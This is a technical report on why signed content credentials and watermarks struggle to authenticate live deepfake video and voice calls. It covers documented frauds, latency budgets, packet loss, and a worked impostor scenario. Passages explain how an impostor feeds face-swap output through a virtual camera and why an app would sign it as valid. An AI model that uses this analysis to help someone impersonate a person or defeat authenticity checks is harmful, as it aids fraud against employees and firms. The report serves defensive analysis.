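# Why content provenance schemes struggle with live synthetic video and voice

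## How faked faces and voices enter a live call

Content provenance is information about where a picture, a recording or a film came from and how people or software have changed it. Several kinds of scheme try to preserve or supply this information. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes an open standard for signed records that travel with a piece of media. Some makers of AI generators hide watermarks, faint signals that a matching detector can find, in what their models produce. Lawmakers in several countries require labels that a viewer can see or hear. Most of these schemes developed around files that one person makes and publishes and another checks hours or years later.

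Software can now alter or generate a face and a voice during a call, fast enough for the speaker to respond naturally. The person at the other end sees and hears the result within a fraction of a second, and may believe it. Such video and voice are called live synthetic media. The popular word "deepfake" covers them too, but it also covers clips prepared in advance, and that difference is important later in this report.

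### Swapped faces, converted voices, generated people

In face replacement, an impostor sits in front of a camera while software replaces his face in each frame with another person's, keeping his expressions and head movements. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) reports tests of two methods. One needs a model trained on at least 5,000 images of the target, which are much easier to get for a film star than for a bank manager. The other needs a single photograph but gives a worse picture at high resolution. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) describes live swaps run on one consumer graphics card. One tool used four reference photographs per target, and the other used ready-made community models.

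Voice conversion is the audio counterpart of a face swap. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, defines it as taking speech from a source speaker and generating the same utterance in the voice of a target speaker. Text-to-speech starts from written words instead. "Voice cloning" usually means building a synthetic voice from a small sample of somebody's speech, often for a text-to-speech system. On a call, an impostor using voice conversion just talks, and can interrupt or change his mind mid-sentence, while text-to-speech requires a person or a language model to compose the words first.

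A fully generated avatar needs no performer. *Runway Characters* (Agarwal, Andeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system in which a voice agent responds to speech and a video model of about 57 billion parameters animates a single still image to match the response, at 24 frames a second. Each conversation occupies four data-centre graphics processors on the provider's side. An impostor could not run this on a laptop but may be able to rent something like it.

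### What the known frauds show

The case most often cited as a live deepfake used prerecorded video, according to Hong Kong police. In January 2024, a finance employee in Hong Kong joined a group video meeting in which every other participant was faked, including his company's British-based chief financial officer and several colleagues. He then sent HK$200 million, about US$25 million, to five local accounts. The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* reports that the engineering firm Arup later confirmed it was the victim. Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan told reporters that the fraudsters had recorded the videos beforehand and that the videos involved no dialogue with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to legislators from June 2024, gives the same account and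 adds that the fraudster ended the meeting under a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message.

According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, police said the gang in the Arup case also held "one-to-one" video conferences with local staff. The public record does not show whether the fakes on those calls answered back. Firc and colleagues and Kohler and colleagues both introduce their work on real-time face swaps with the Arup case, but the police account does not support using it as a real-time example.

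In May 2024, a second fake chief financial officer in Hong Kong kept a trading company employee on a video call for nearly 30 minutes and told the employee to transfer nearly HK$4 million. According to the Hong Kong Government, the police again believe that the fraudster altered public footage and played it into the meeting. Half an hour is a long time to sustain a meeting with a recording, so the call could conceivably have included a live element, but nobody has published evidence of one.

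The romance-fraud ring that Hong Kong police broke up in October 2024 is a better candidate for a live deepfake. Officers arrested 27 people and put the takings at more than $46 million. *Deepfake romance scam raked in $46 million from men across Asia*, by CNN's Jessie Yeung, recounts how men from Taiwan to India received "wrong number" texts from supposedly attractive women, and how video calls persuaded them that the women existed. The trade publication Dark Reading's *Hong Kong Crime Ring Swindles Victims Out of $46M* (2024) describes real-time deepfakes, with tools that altered both face and voice. CNN's account of the police briefing does not use the phrase "real-time", but the description is plausible because a courtship over video is hard to conduct with recordings. Kohler and colleagues also mention an impostor who met a senior US senator by video as a Ukrainian diplomat. No money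 moved in that case, but the impostor would have had to respond to the senator live.

Loss figures are larger but less specific, because they include uses of AI other than live calls. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 22,364 complaints with AI-related information and $893,346,472 in losses, about 4% of all losses in the report. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses, or about seven-tenths, but the AI involved may be a chatbot that writes messages or a celebrity video on social media. Business email compromise, the category closest to a fake executive asking for a transfer, accounts for 135 of the complaints and $30.3 million, or 1% of all losses from that crime. Even this figure includes emails written by chatbots. Scams that use the voice of a relative in distress cost victims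 a little over $5 million.

The FBI entry that most resembles live synthesis concerns job interviews. It describes applicants on camera whose lips do not quite match the voice, or who cough without the picture showing it, and calls this voice spoofing or "potentially" voice deepfakes. The FBI counted 691 employment complaints with an AI element, with losses of almost $13 million. None of its totals separates live synthesis from prepared clips or from text. The totals may also be too low, because a victim who never suspected AI would not mention it.

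Confirmed cases from 2026 are scarcer than the headlines suggest. Hong Kong police recorded no deepfake-related scams among 11,565 technology crimes from January to May, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026). That zero may mean that nobody recognised the fakes. Stone's *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (2026) reports that in July the FBI warned of AI-generated videos showing one of its senior leaders, but scammers had posted these on social media, not used them in live calls. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues in which 4,100 American adults heard or read AI-voiced scam calls. The overall compliance rate was 16.5%, but these were also recordings and transcripts, not live calls. Impersonating an executive live is technically possible, but there is little documentation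 of it, and most of the well-documented losses come from cruder methods.

### From the impostor's camera to the employee's screen

In the test case used here, a finance employee receives a meeting invitation in the name of her chief financial officer. The man she sees on the call has the officer's face and voice. He answers her questions, mentions a confidential acquisition and asks her to send money to a new account before the end of the day. He is an impostor using an ordinary computer with a good graphics card, and he has not broken into her company's systems or the calling app. He runs the face and voice software himself, so he chooses the version and what, if anything, it adds to its output.

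An attacker's webcam and microphone capture his real face and voice. Software then replaces the face, converts the voice and sends the altered video to a virtual camera, a driver that the operating system lists alongside the real webcams. The calling app receives this video as it would from any webcam. A virtual microphone can deliver the converted voice in the same way. Firc and colleagues used a virtual camera in all 72 of their attack sessions and point out that it requires no tampering with a server or the network.

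After that, every component handles the impostor's stream as it would an honest caller's. The app's encoder compresses picture and sound, discarding detail that people hardly notice. The app then splits the result into small packets, encrypts them and sends them, often with WebRTC, the set of standards that browsers and many calling apps use for live media. In a group call, the packets go to a media server, which forwards each participant's stream and sometimes decodes and re-encodes it. If the employee dials in by phone, a gateway converts the sound to a format the telephone network can carry, and the picture is lost. At her end, a buffer holds packets briefly to even out their arrival, the app conceals gaps left by missing packets, and a decoder feeds her screen and speaker.

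This order of events causes most of the trouble for provenance. The fake enters before the calling app processes anything, so the app's encryption protects it just as it would protect a call from the real officer. Nearly everything after that point can change the data, including compression, packet loss, re-encoding and the telephone gateway. A signature over the exact bytes of a video frame would fail at the first re-encoding, and a hidden signal has to survive all of these changes.

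### The time budget

To decide how much delay a conversation can tolerate, engineers usually start from *One-way transmission time* (2003), also known as Recommendation G.114, published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The ITU still lists it as in force. If sound gets from one person's mouth to the other's ear in under 150 milliseconds (ms), most uses feel essentially immediate, though even delays below 100 ms can affect some highly interactive tasks. The better-known 400 ms figure is an upper limit for network planning, and delays below it may still be uncomfortable.

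An honest long-distance call already spends much of the 150 ms. The ITU allows 5 microseconds per kilometre of optical fibre, so 9,600 km, roughly London to Hong Kong in a straight line, costs 48 ms. The speech codec, the software that compresses the voice, must collect a whole frame of sound before it can start, and many codecs also look ahead into the next frame. For an internet call with one frame per packet, the ITU puts the minimum codec delay at

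2 × frame length + look-ahead

With 20 ms frames and 5 ms of look-ahead, the codec adds 45 ms. This figure allows a full 20 ms to process each frame, so a modern laptop should do better. Fibre and codec together take 93 ms, which leaves 57 ms for the receiving buffer, the media server and the sound hardware.

Voice conversion adds more delay. *RT-VC* (2025) reports 61.4 ms, made up of 32 ms of look-ahead, a 15 ms chunk of input and 14.4 ms of processing on an Apple M3 processor. This brings the running total to 154 ms, which is over the threshold even before the buffer's delay is added.

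This will not expose him. Agarwal and colleagues cite research on conversation showing that people take 208 ms on average to answer one another. On the line just described, the employee would hear a genuine officer's reply 394 ms after she stopped talking (93 ms out, 208 ms for him to react, and 93 ms back). The impostor's reply would take 455 ms. Hardly anyone would notice the difference, and anyone who did would blame the connection.

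Among other converters, *Zero-VC* (2026) processes speech in 20 ms frames with no look-ahead, while *TVTSyn* (2026), *MeanVC* (2025) and *X-VC* (2026) wait for a longer stretch of speech before converting it.

| Voice converter | Delay | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| *Zero-VC* | 20 ms | Frame length only; computing adds about 1 ms on a server processor |
| *RT-VC* | 61.4 ms | Look-ahead, chunk and processing |
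| *TVTSyn* | about 79 ms | Chunk and processing, on a graphics processor |
| *MeanVC* | 211.5 ms | A 160 ms chunk and 51.5 ms of processing, on one processor core |
| *X-VC* | 240 ms | The model's waiting time, before any computing |

In most of these systems, the delay is largely time spent waiting for sound to arrive, so a faster chip can shorten only the rest. Waiting for more sound makes the speech steadier and more intelligible. A short reported delay also doesn't guarantee that a system can keep up with a live call. *TVTSyn* reports 132 ms without a graphics processor, but at that setting the computer needs 1.2 seconds to process each second of speech and would fall steadily behind.

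For video at 30 frames a second, software has to finish a frame every 33 ms throughout the call. The single-photograph swap that Kohler and colleagues tried took 11 to 12 minutes to process 10 minutes of high-definition video, or 37 to 40 ms a frame. Lowering the resolution would close that gap. Reenactment, which animates a model of the target's head with the impostor's expressions, can be slower. The system in *A Controllable 3D Deepfake Generation Framework with Gaussian Splatting* (2025) reached 14.45 frames a second, about half the rate of a normal call.

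A face swap can keep up with the frame rate and still run late, because it can process several frames at once. The best measure of the whole process comes from Firc and colleagues, who asked people to turn their heads, smile or cover part of the face on command. With a face swap running, the same six people took a median of 1.0 second longer to satisfy the checking software. That second includes synthesis, the virtual camera and the time the checker needed to accept the gesture, so it is not the delay of the picture alone. If the picture runs later than the voice, the impostor has to delay the voice to match, and vice versa. Viewers can detect sound that leads the picture by 45 ms or trails it by 125 ms, according to thresholds that Agarwal and colleagues cite.

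Generated avatars are much slower. In tests of Runway's system, the median time from the end of the user's speech to the avatar's first sound was 2.13 seconds, of which the voice agent took 1.42 seconds and the video pipeline 0.49. When interrupted, the avatar kept talking for another 0.78 seconds. An employee would probably find a fake chief financial officer with these delays sluggish, which is one reason to expect that, for now, a live impostor will be a person using a faked face. The delay is likely to shrink, however. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a speech model that responds in 0.27 seconds. If it replaced the voice agent, the avatar would start to reply in about one second.

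The time left for marking and checking differs between the sender and the receiver. The video-call system *ReVo* (2026), which sends three-dimensional pictures and so needs more computation than an ordinary app, takes 12 ms per frame at the sender and up to 25.9 ms at the receiver. With 33 ms per frame, that leaves roughly 21 ms at the sender and 7 ms at the receiver for anything else on the same hardware. Marking at the sender has to fit into the remaining time on every frame, and if it needs a window of sound or video to work on, it delays every honest call by the length of that window.

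The receiver has more choice. Her app can hold back picture and sound until a check has finished, which delays the conversation, or it can play them immediately while the check runs, which means she hears the request before any warning appears. If the request is for a payment, a warning that comes ten seconds late can still stop the transfer, because a transfer takes minutes to set up.

### Four questions that one call raises

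Discussions of provenance often conflate four questions: who sent the media, whether anyone changed it on the way, whether AI generated it, and whether the request is legitimate. In the example call, these questions have different answers. Encryption kept the video intact between the impostor's app and the employee's, but that did not help her.

The third question can mislead in the other direction, because the real officer might be using AI himself. King lists voice conversion among the standard methods for hiding a speaker's identity for privacy, and traces the term "voice cloning" to work on synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease. Correctly detecting a synthetic voice therefore does not show that the caller is a thief. Conversely, the real officer might call from his own laptop, with his own face, and ask for money he has no authority to move.

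Each family of schemes aims at only part of this:

- Signed credentials, such as those of C2PA, address who vouched for a piece of media and whether anyone altered it after signing.
- Watermarks address whether AI generated the sound or picture, provided that the generator embeds a mark.
- Labels put the answer to that same question in front of a person, provided that somebody attaches them.
- Authentication addresses who is calling and, if the company applies it to the payment as well as the caller, whether the request is legitimate.

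## Why signed credentials fit broadcasts better than calls

C2PA calls its signed record a manifest, or Content Credentials in public. Its engineers designed the manifest for finished files and later adapted it to live broadcasts.

### A manifest on a finished file

A manifest relies on hashes, signatures and certificates. A hash function reduces any amount of data to a short number, often 32 bytes long. Changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different hash, and constructing a second file with the same hash should be infeasible. The signer computes a digital signature from the hash using a private key, which he keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that the public key belongs to a particular company or product. Checking software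 accepts the certificate if it already trusts the authority.

An example in an early version of the C2PA specification describes a camera that records several statements, called assertions, about itself and the picture it has just taken, including a thumbnail and hashes of the image. The camera lists the assertions in a "claim", signs the claim and embeds it all in the JPEG file. Slides from C2PA (2021) show that each assertion, such as the author's name or the location, has its own hash. The claim contains those hashes, and the signature covers the claim, so anyone who later alters the location or a pixel causes a mismatch in the hashes or the signature.

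Video is harder to sign because the manifest sits inside the file it describes. The hash has to skip the manifest's own bytes. Inserting the manifest also moves the data after it, which invalidates the tables that record where an MP4 file's parts are. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification (2026) lets signing software reserve space in advance, or work out the manifest's final size, correct the tables, hash the file and then insert the manifest. For video that a player downloads in pieces, the manifest can hold a tree of hashes that lets the player check each piece separately, but the signer needs every piece before completing the tree.

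Checking a file gives one of three results, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). "Valid" means that the signature and hashes match, though the signer may be a stranger. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's trust list. "No Content Credentials found" means that the maker's tool never attached any or that they were later removed, which can happen when someone takes a screenshot. The guidance refers to products' signing certificates, so a "trusted" result may name a camera maker or software company rather than the person in the picture. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance tests.

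### Signing a stream that has not ended

A live broadcast has no finished file to hash. C2PA deferred this problem in a 2021 slide on live content. It addressed the problem in version 2.3 of its specification, dated 5 January 2026, and in February C2PA (2026) announced support for live video in broadcasting and streaming.

Internet broadcasters already cut live video into segments of up to ten seconds, according to Irdeto, a video security company. They commonly package the segments in the ISO base media file format (ISO BMFF), the format behind MP4, which arranges data in labelled blocks called boxes. An initialisation segment contains the information the player needs to decode the segments that follow. C2PA's live method hashes and signs each segment separately, and its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes two ways to do this.

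Under section 19.3, every segment carries a complete manifest. It contains a hash of that segment's bytes, an identifier for the stream, a sequence number that rises with each segment, and the identifier of the previous segment's manifest. This last identifier links the segments in a chain, so a player can detect if any are dropped, repeated or reordered. The Streaming Video Technology Alliance, an industry group, documents a library for players that check such streams. According to its *Manifest Box Validation*, each segment has its own signature, and the player needs no initialisation segment or extra keys to check it.

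Section 19.4 saves space by sending the full manifest at the start, in the initialisation segment. That manifest lists the public halves of one or more session keys, key pairs that the broadcaster creates for this stream and uses for a limited time. Each session key must also sign the broadcaster's certificate to show that the two belong together. After that, each segment needs only a small signed message with its sequence number, its hash and the identifier of the manifest in force. In the specification's example, one session key starts at 10:00 with segment 175 and the next at 11:00 with segment 1,975, which works out at two seconds per segment. Each key is valid for 65 minutes, which leaves five minutes of overlap for the changeover.

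SVTA's *VSI/EMSG Validation* describes a procedure in which the player checks the manifest and extracts the session keys once, then uses those keys to check every segment. Haller, who presents a working demonstration, says the player looks for a signature from the current session, a hash that matches the segment's bytes, and sequence numbers without a gap. If a check fails, the player marks the segment on screen but keeps playing by default.

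Session keys reduce the overhead considerably. Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026) describes a prototype in which they added 0.56% to the bandwidth. Earlier work had reported about 5% for a manifest in every segment, at video rates below 1.5 Mbit/s. The two figures come from different experiments, and the company has an interest in the result. Its researchers contributed to the live-video section of the standard, according to Unified Streaming's *MPEG 153 summarized by streaming standards emissary Mohamad Raad* (2026). Session keys almost certainly still add less overhead, because a full manifest repeats the certificates and assertions every time and the small message used with session keys does not.

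Signed credentials suit broadcasters because viewers know which organisation to expect, any number of them can check the same signed segment, and a delay of a few seconds bothers almost nobody. The likely attacker also substitutes content after the stream leaves the broadcaster, so a signature made at the source can expose the change. Unified Streaming's prototype, for example, includes tests against a "man in the middle" who takes leaked content and retransmits it in other live streams. Priestley (2026), in *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS*, reports that Reuters and Sony have included C2PA records in a workflow that covers editing, packaging and distribution. Near-live news leaves time to finish a piece of video before signing it.

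### Where the live method falls short of a call

Version 2.4 has since become the current version, but nothing C2PA has announced suggests that it covers calls. C2PA's July 2026 guidance describes live streaming as a way of "distributing real-time or recorded communications". That wording could include a video call, but it refers to a streaming feature. In September, *Open Source C2PA live-streaming ingestion with WebRTC using Digitally Signed Content* (2026), a programme entry from the broadcasting trade fair IBC, still described the live method as limited to ISO BMFF and without support for the kind of stream that WebRTC sends.

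That stream has no boxes, so it has no standard place for a manifest or the small signed message, though engineers could define one.

Segment length is a harder problem for calls. The signed message travels inside the segment it describes, and the sender can't hash a two-second segment until two seconds have passed. That delay is more than 13 times the 150 ms within which a conversation feels immediate.

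Cutting the segment down to a single frame would remove the wait, but a manifest takes about the same space however little video it covers. If the 5% figure came from two-second segments at 1.5 Mbit/s, each manifest would occupy about 19 kilobytes, and sending one with each of 30 frames a second would take 4.5 Mbit/s, three times as much as the video. Bare signatures are much smaller. With the type of key in the specification's example, each takes 64 bytes, or about 15 kbit/s at 30 frames a second. That is still a lot for speech, because a 20 ms packet at 32 kbit/s holds 80 bytes of sound, and a signature on every packet would add 80% to that.

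Another option is to send the picture and sound immediately and the signature afterward. The employee's app would finish checking each second of the call about a second late, which is still soon enough to stop a payment.

### Signatures inside the video stream

Digitally Signed Content makes such an arrangement possible. The Joint Video Experts Team, which develops the H.264, H.265 and H.266 compression standards, designed it for all three. It puts signatures in the compressed video itself, in supplementary messages between the coded pictures, rather than in the packaging around the video, as C2PA's live method does. It therefore works with any container or with none.

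Pfaff, Sühring and colleagues describe how to sign a video stream in *Trustworthy Authentication Mechanism for Video Coding at an Elementary Stream Level*. The encoder first inserts a message that marks the content as signed, specifies the hash method and refers to the signer's certificate. It then groups the coded video into chunks, hashes each chunk and adds a message with the signature. The receiver has to get the public key through an independent, trusted route, because otherwise an impostor could supply his own key with his own video.

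Each signature also covers the hash of the previous chunk, so an attacker cannot rearrange genuine chunks into a misleading order without detection. Someone who joins a stream midway lacks the previous hash and cannot check the first chunk she receives, but successfully verifying the next chunk confirms the first as well. The signature also covers flags that mark the intended start and end of the signed content. These flags expose any cut at either end and let a broadcaster stop signing before an advertisement and resume after it.

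Group calls would benefit from another feature, substreams, which gives each layer of a video its own signature. An encoder can produce, for instance, a base layer at 15 frames a second and an extra layer that raises the rate to 30. A media server can then drop the extra layer for a participant with a slow connection. If one signature covered both layers, dropping the extra one would break the check. With separate signatures, the receiver can check the base layer alone. Checking the extra layer still requires the base layer, which prevents an attacker from combining layers that do not belong together.

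Signed sound and signed pictures can likewise both be genuine but come from different occasions. To link them, the sender puts the same identifier under both signatures, and the receiver checks that the identifiers match. Signing the sound requires a counterpart to the video method in the audio standards, which the standards group MPEG was still developing when Pfaff and colleagues wrote. Calls would need further work because most WebRTC apps compress speech with Opus, which is not an MPEG format. Linking the two would not stop the impostor anyway, because he supplies both the face and the voice.

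Fluendo, a multimedia software company, built a working open-source implementation with sponsorship from Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute where Pfaff and colleagues work. Fluendo's *DSC Development Container* includes plugins for signing and checking. The demonstration in IBC's programme, scheduled for 12 September 2026, was to go further by using WebRTC. A computer would encode a live source in H.265 with C2PA data and send it to a server, and a viewer's software would fetch the stream from there and check it. Neither IBC nor Fluendo appears to have published results since, including figures for delay or for how many chunks passed. The plan was for a one-way feed, so even if the demonstration worked and removed the container problem, it did not test a conversation.

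### Lost packets

Broadcast players usually fetch segments over connections that resend missing data, and they buffer several seconds of video to allow time for this. Calling apps have no such buffer, so they skip or patch whatever does not arrive in time. People tolerate the occasional smear or crackle, but a single missing packet completely changes a chunk's hash, and the whole chunk fails verification.

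Take video at 2 Mbit/s in packets of 1,200 bytes. Each packet holds 9,600 bits, so one second of video fills about 208 packets. If the network loses a share p of the packets, independently of one another, and the app repairs nothing, the chance that a chunk of n packets arrives whole is

(1 − p)^n

| Length of chunk | Packets | Arrives whole at 0.1% loss | Arrives whole at 1% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
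| One frame (1/30 s) | 7 | 99% | 93% |
| 100 ms | 21 | 98% | 81% |
| 1 second | 208 | 81% | 12% |
| 2 seconds | 417 | 66% | 1.5% |

Chained hashes make this worse. To check a one-second chunk, the receiver also needs the hash of the previous chunk, which it computes from the video it received. Both chunks must arrive whole, so the last row of the table applies. Pfaff and colleagues write that a decoder should regard data that fails the check as fake. On a call with 1% loss and no repair, a decoder following that rule would treat nearly every second of the real officer's video as fake.

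Real calls would do better because losses tend to come in bursts, and a burst ruins only one or two chunks, while the same number of scattered losses would ruin many. The receiving app can also request missing packets again. If the network loses 1% of the second copies too, the effective loss falls to 0.01%, and about 98% of one-second chunks would arrive whole.

When a video packet is lost between London and Hong Kong, the request for a second copy and the copy itself spend at least 96 ms in the fibre, so the copy may arrive too late to be shown. The app could still keep it for the signature check, but the check would then confirm what the caller's app sent, while the employee had watched a slightly different version with the gaps patched. Lost speech is less likely to be recovered, because apps often conceal a missing audio packet instead of requesting it again.

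A design in which the sender signs a list of every packet's hash would avoid the all-or-nothing result, because losing one packet would leave the other 207 checkable. At 32 bytes per hash, the list would add 2.7% to the stream. Packet loss is a serious obstacle to the existing formats, but engineers could probably work around it.

### Media servers, encryption and blurred backgrounds

A media server that re-encodes video breaks the sender's signature, but broadcast software has a workaround. The documentation for Norsk, a tool for building live-video systems, describes a relay that verifies the incoming signature, signs its own output and records the incoming manifest as the parent. If the relay has no verified parent for a segment, it still signs the output, but omits the link and raises a notification. In a group call, the same approach would make the meeting provider the signer of what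 the employee sees, and she would have to trust that the provider's server had changed nothing important.

End-to-end encryption rules that arrangement out. Only the participants hold the keys, so the server can forward or drop their video but cannot decode it, re-encode it or sign a new version. This helps the sender's signature, because the bytes that arrive are the ones the sender signed. Browsers may also have a convenient place to add that signature. Slides from W3C (2020), the web standards body, describe an experimental interface that lets an app add its own processing step, such as encryption, to outgoing and incoming media. An app could use the same step to sign outgoing media.

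However, encryption already lets the receiver detect tampering in transit, so on a call between two people, a signature would mainly add a certificate with a name in it and a record that someone could check afterward.

Honest callers also alter their own video. W3C (2024) lists separating a speaker from the background, for blur or removal, among the uses WebRTC should support. If the camera signs the video, blurring the background invalidates the signature. Signing in the app after the blur avoids this, but the app then signs whatever video it receives, including the output of a virtual camera.

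A compromise based on C2PA's file format would have each program that changes the picture add its own entry, so the record would list the camera, then the blur, then the calling app. The employee would have to trust every program in the chain to record its changes accurately, but the impostor controls the software on his computer and can label a face swap as a blur. Preventing that would require the hardware to prove which camera and programs were involved, which is a form of authentication.

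### What a perfect signature would leave open

Suppose that engineers solved all of these problems and every second of the impostor's call arrived with an intact signature. The employee would still not know whether the face was real, for reasons that have nothing to do with networks:

1. A valid signature shows that somebody with a particular private key signed this data and that nobody has changed it since.
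2. Signing software works on bytes, and it works the same way whether they came from a lens or from a face-swapping model.
3. A correctly signed stream can therefore show a synthetic face.
4. A missing credential points to a fake only if honest calls usually have one.
5. Almost no calls have one today.
6. A missing credential therefore says nothing about whether a call is fake.

A defender of credentials could object to the second premise, since C2PA's format can record that AI generated or altered the content, and compliant software would do so. That helps when the software's owner is honest. Pfaff and colleagues point out that rules on marking AI content affect only lawful generators, and that malicious users may omit or remove the marks.

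C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with working applications of Content Credentials, which are attached to photos, videos and other media. Despite this popularity, the standard has no method for attaching them to calls.

Some arithmetic shows how little a missing credential means. Let h be the share of honest calls that carry a valid credential, and f the share of fraudulent calls that do. When the employee finds no credential, the odds that the call is fraudulent change by a factor of

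(1 − f) / (1 − h)

If 1% of honest calls and no fraudulent ones carry credentials, a missing credential multiplies the odds of fraud by only 1.01, so the recipient learns almost nothing from it. C2PA advises people to treat content with missing or invalid credentials cautiously. This is good advice for a photograph that claims to come from an agency that signs all its work, but for calls in 2026 it would mean being equally cautious about nearly all of them.

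### If every calling app signed

Supporters of credentials can answer that this is a problem of adoption. Once nearly all honest calls carry a credential, a call without one stands out. In the formula, if h rises to 99% while f stays at zero, the factor rises to 100. The web offers a precedent from 2018, when Google's Chrome browser began marking all unencrypted pages as "not secure" after most sites had adopted encryption.

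Even then, most warnings would be false alarms. If one call in 100,000 came from an impostor, then for every fraudulent call, about 1,000 honest ones would lack a credential. A company could reasonably act on a warning when a caller asks for money, but it could not treat every unsigned call as an attack.

The assumption that f stays at zero is the weaker part of the answer. The impostor in the example uses an ordinary calling app, and if that app signs every call, it signs his. Then f rises to match h, and the factor falls back to 1. Signing every call helps only if the credential depends on something the impostor cannot get, such as the real officer's key or proof that a physical camera supplied the picture.

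Credentials that identify a person or a device reduce privacy. C2PA (2025) describes adoption as opt-in and says its specifications should meet privacy requirements and respect human rights. Its assessment of possible harms is meant to cover disproportionate risks to vulnerable groups. But if everyone else signed, opting out would look suspicious. This would affect a whistleblower who calls a journalist, or someone who disguises their voice for fear of being found.

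A signature can also outlast the conversation. A speaker can argue that somebody faked an ordinary recording, but if the recording is signed, another participant could show outsiders years later that the stream came from the holder of a particular key. An app could avoid much of this problem by signing in its own name and leaving out the caller's, but an impostor using the app would get the same credential.

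### The fake officer's credential

If the example call took place today, the employee would see no credential, but she wouldn't see one on a call from her real chief financial officer either. If the meeting provider adopted Digitally Signed Content, the app would sign the swapped face it received from the impostor's virtual camera. The chunks that arrived whole would pass the check, because the app did send that video and nobody altered it on the way.

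A fraudster can play altered public footage into a video meeting, as Hong Kong police believe one did in May 2024. If he uses a virtual camera, it passes on only the picture, so any manifest attached to the original clip is lost, and the meeting app signs the new stream. If the provider displays a badge for valid signatures, an employee on the call sees one beside the face of the company officer he is impersonating, which may make her more willing to send the money he asks for.

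## Watermarking voice and video while a call is running

A watermark is part of the sound or picture itself, so it needs no container or signature over exact bytes, and unlike a manifest, it passes through a virtual camera. It is hard to use on a live call because software has to add the mark within milliseconds, and a detector has to find it after the calling software has compressed the sound and filled gaps in it, without regularly flagging honest callers.

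### Hiding a signal and finding it again

Most recent watermarks come from two neural networks that developers train together: an embedder, which adds a faint signal, and a detector, which learns to find it. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe a much-tested example for speech, AudioSeal. Its embedder takes speech s and computes a watermark δ of the same length. The marked speech is

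s + δ

During training, software damages the marked speech with noise, filters, echo or compression, and replaces some stretches with silence or unmarked sound. The detector estimates the probability that the mark is present in each of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the detector's errors, so the embedder learns to place the mark where it will survive the damage. Other penalties keep the mark inaudible. One uses auditory masking, in which a loud sound keeps people from hearing a quieter one that occurs at the same time in the same frequency range. This lets the embedder hide more energy under the loud parts of speech. The detector flags a recording if the average of its estimates exceeds 0.5.

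This kind of watermark can simply mean "AI-generated". AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message, which has 65,536 possible values and could identify a model version or a customer's account. The message is more fragile than the watermark alone because every bit has to be read correctly.

*CallShield* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) measured how fragile a voice watermark is. Its watermark identifies a genuine caller rather than labelling AI speech, but a call damages both kinds in the same ways. On clean telephone speech, the decoder recovered 92% of individual bits and 67% of complete 16-bit messages. If errors struck bits independently, only 26% of messages (0.92^16) would have arrived intact, so the errors must be concentrated in certain clips. Many failures occurred in silence, long low vowels and tonal background noise, where there is little sound to hide a watermark in. A stronger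 watermark raised recovery to 98% of bits and 85% of messages but slightly reduced measured sound quality.

*Video Seal* (Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues, 2024) shrinks a frame to 256 by 256 pixels and computes a faint pattern that carries 96 bits. It then enlarges the pattern to the frame's original size and adds it to the picture. To save computation, it does this for one frame in four and copies the pattern onto the next three. The extractor reads each frame separately and averages its estimate of each bit over all the frames. Copying can leave a visible shadow when the picture moves quickly, but someone sitting at a desk moves little.

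### Embedding without looking ahead

An embedder that works on a finished file can use the sound before and after a given moment. On a call, it would have to wait for the later sound, which delays the conversation. According to Rabhi and colleagues, AudioSeal in its original form and three other well-known speech watermarks need about a second of audio or more, and one second is already nearly seven times the 150 ms budget.

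Their own embedder uses only past sound and puts one bit in each 40 ms frame, or 25 bits a second. Embedding takes another 12 ms on average, so speech can leave up to 52 ms late. The London to Hong Kong call described earlier had 57 ms to spare after the fibre and the codec, and this delay would use up nearly all of it. Shorter frames of 20 to 30 ms would reduce the wait, but the researchers found the bits in them harder to detect.

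A streaming embedder can also keep intermediate results from earlier chunks of speech as it marks each new one. This gives the network context without making the caller wait for it. The *AudioSeal* page on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, describes a December 2024 version that works this way.

*Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach for phones. An app bounces inaudible sound off the speaker's moving face and uses the reflections to mark genuine live speech. An iPhone 17 Pro needs 15 ms to mark 200 ms of speech, and a Motorola Edge from 2020 needs 161 ms. Even the older phone keeps up, but the researchers report an added delay of "less than 200 ms", which could exceed the total delay a conversation can tolerate. Computing power is a smaller obstacle than this delay. *CochlearMark* (2026), for example, describes a 145-kilobyte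 model that embeds and detects watermarks faster than real time on an ordinary processor.

A system that generates speech can add the watermark during generation, with almost no extra delay. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) does this for Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. Moshi produces speech as a sequence of tokens, each standing for a short piece of sound, and the watermark biases its choice of tokens. The bias survives compression by low-bitrate neural codecs, which reproduce the tokens, but not cropping or a shift of less than one frame. This makes detection harder on a call, because the detector has no reliable way to find where the original frames began, though it could try many starting points.

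Video Seal's scheme also suits streaming because it copies patterns only to later frames. At 30 frames a second, the embedder runs 7.5 times a second. If it cannot finish in the roughly 21 ms per frame that a demanding video app leaves free, the app could apply each new pattern one frame late.

### A marked voice on its way to the employee

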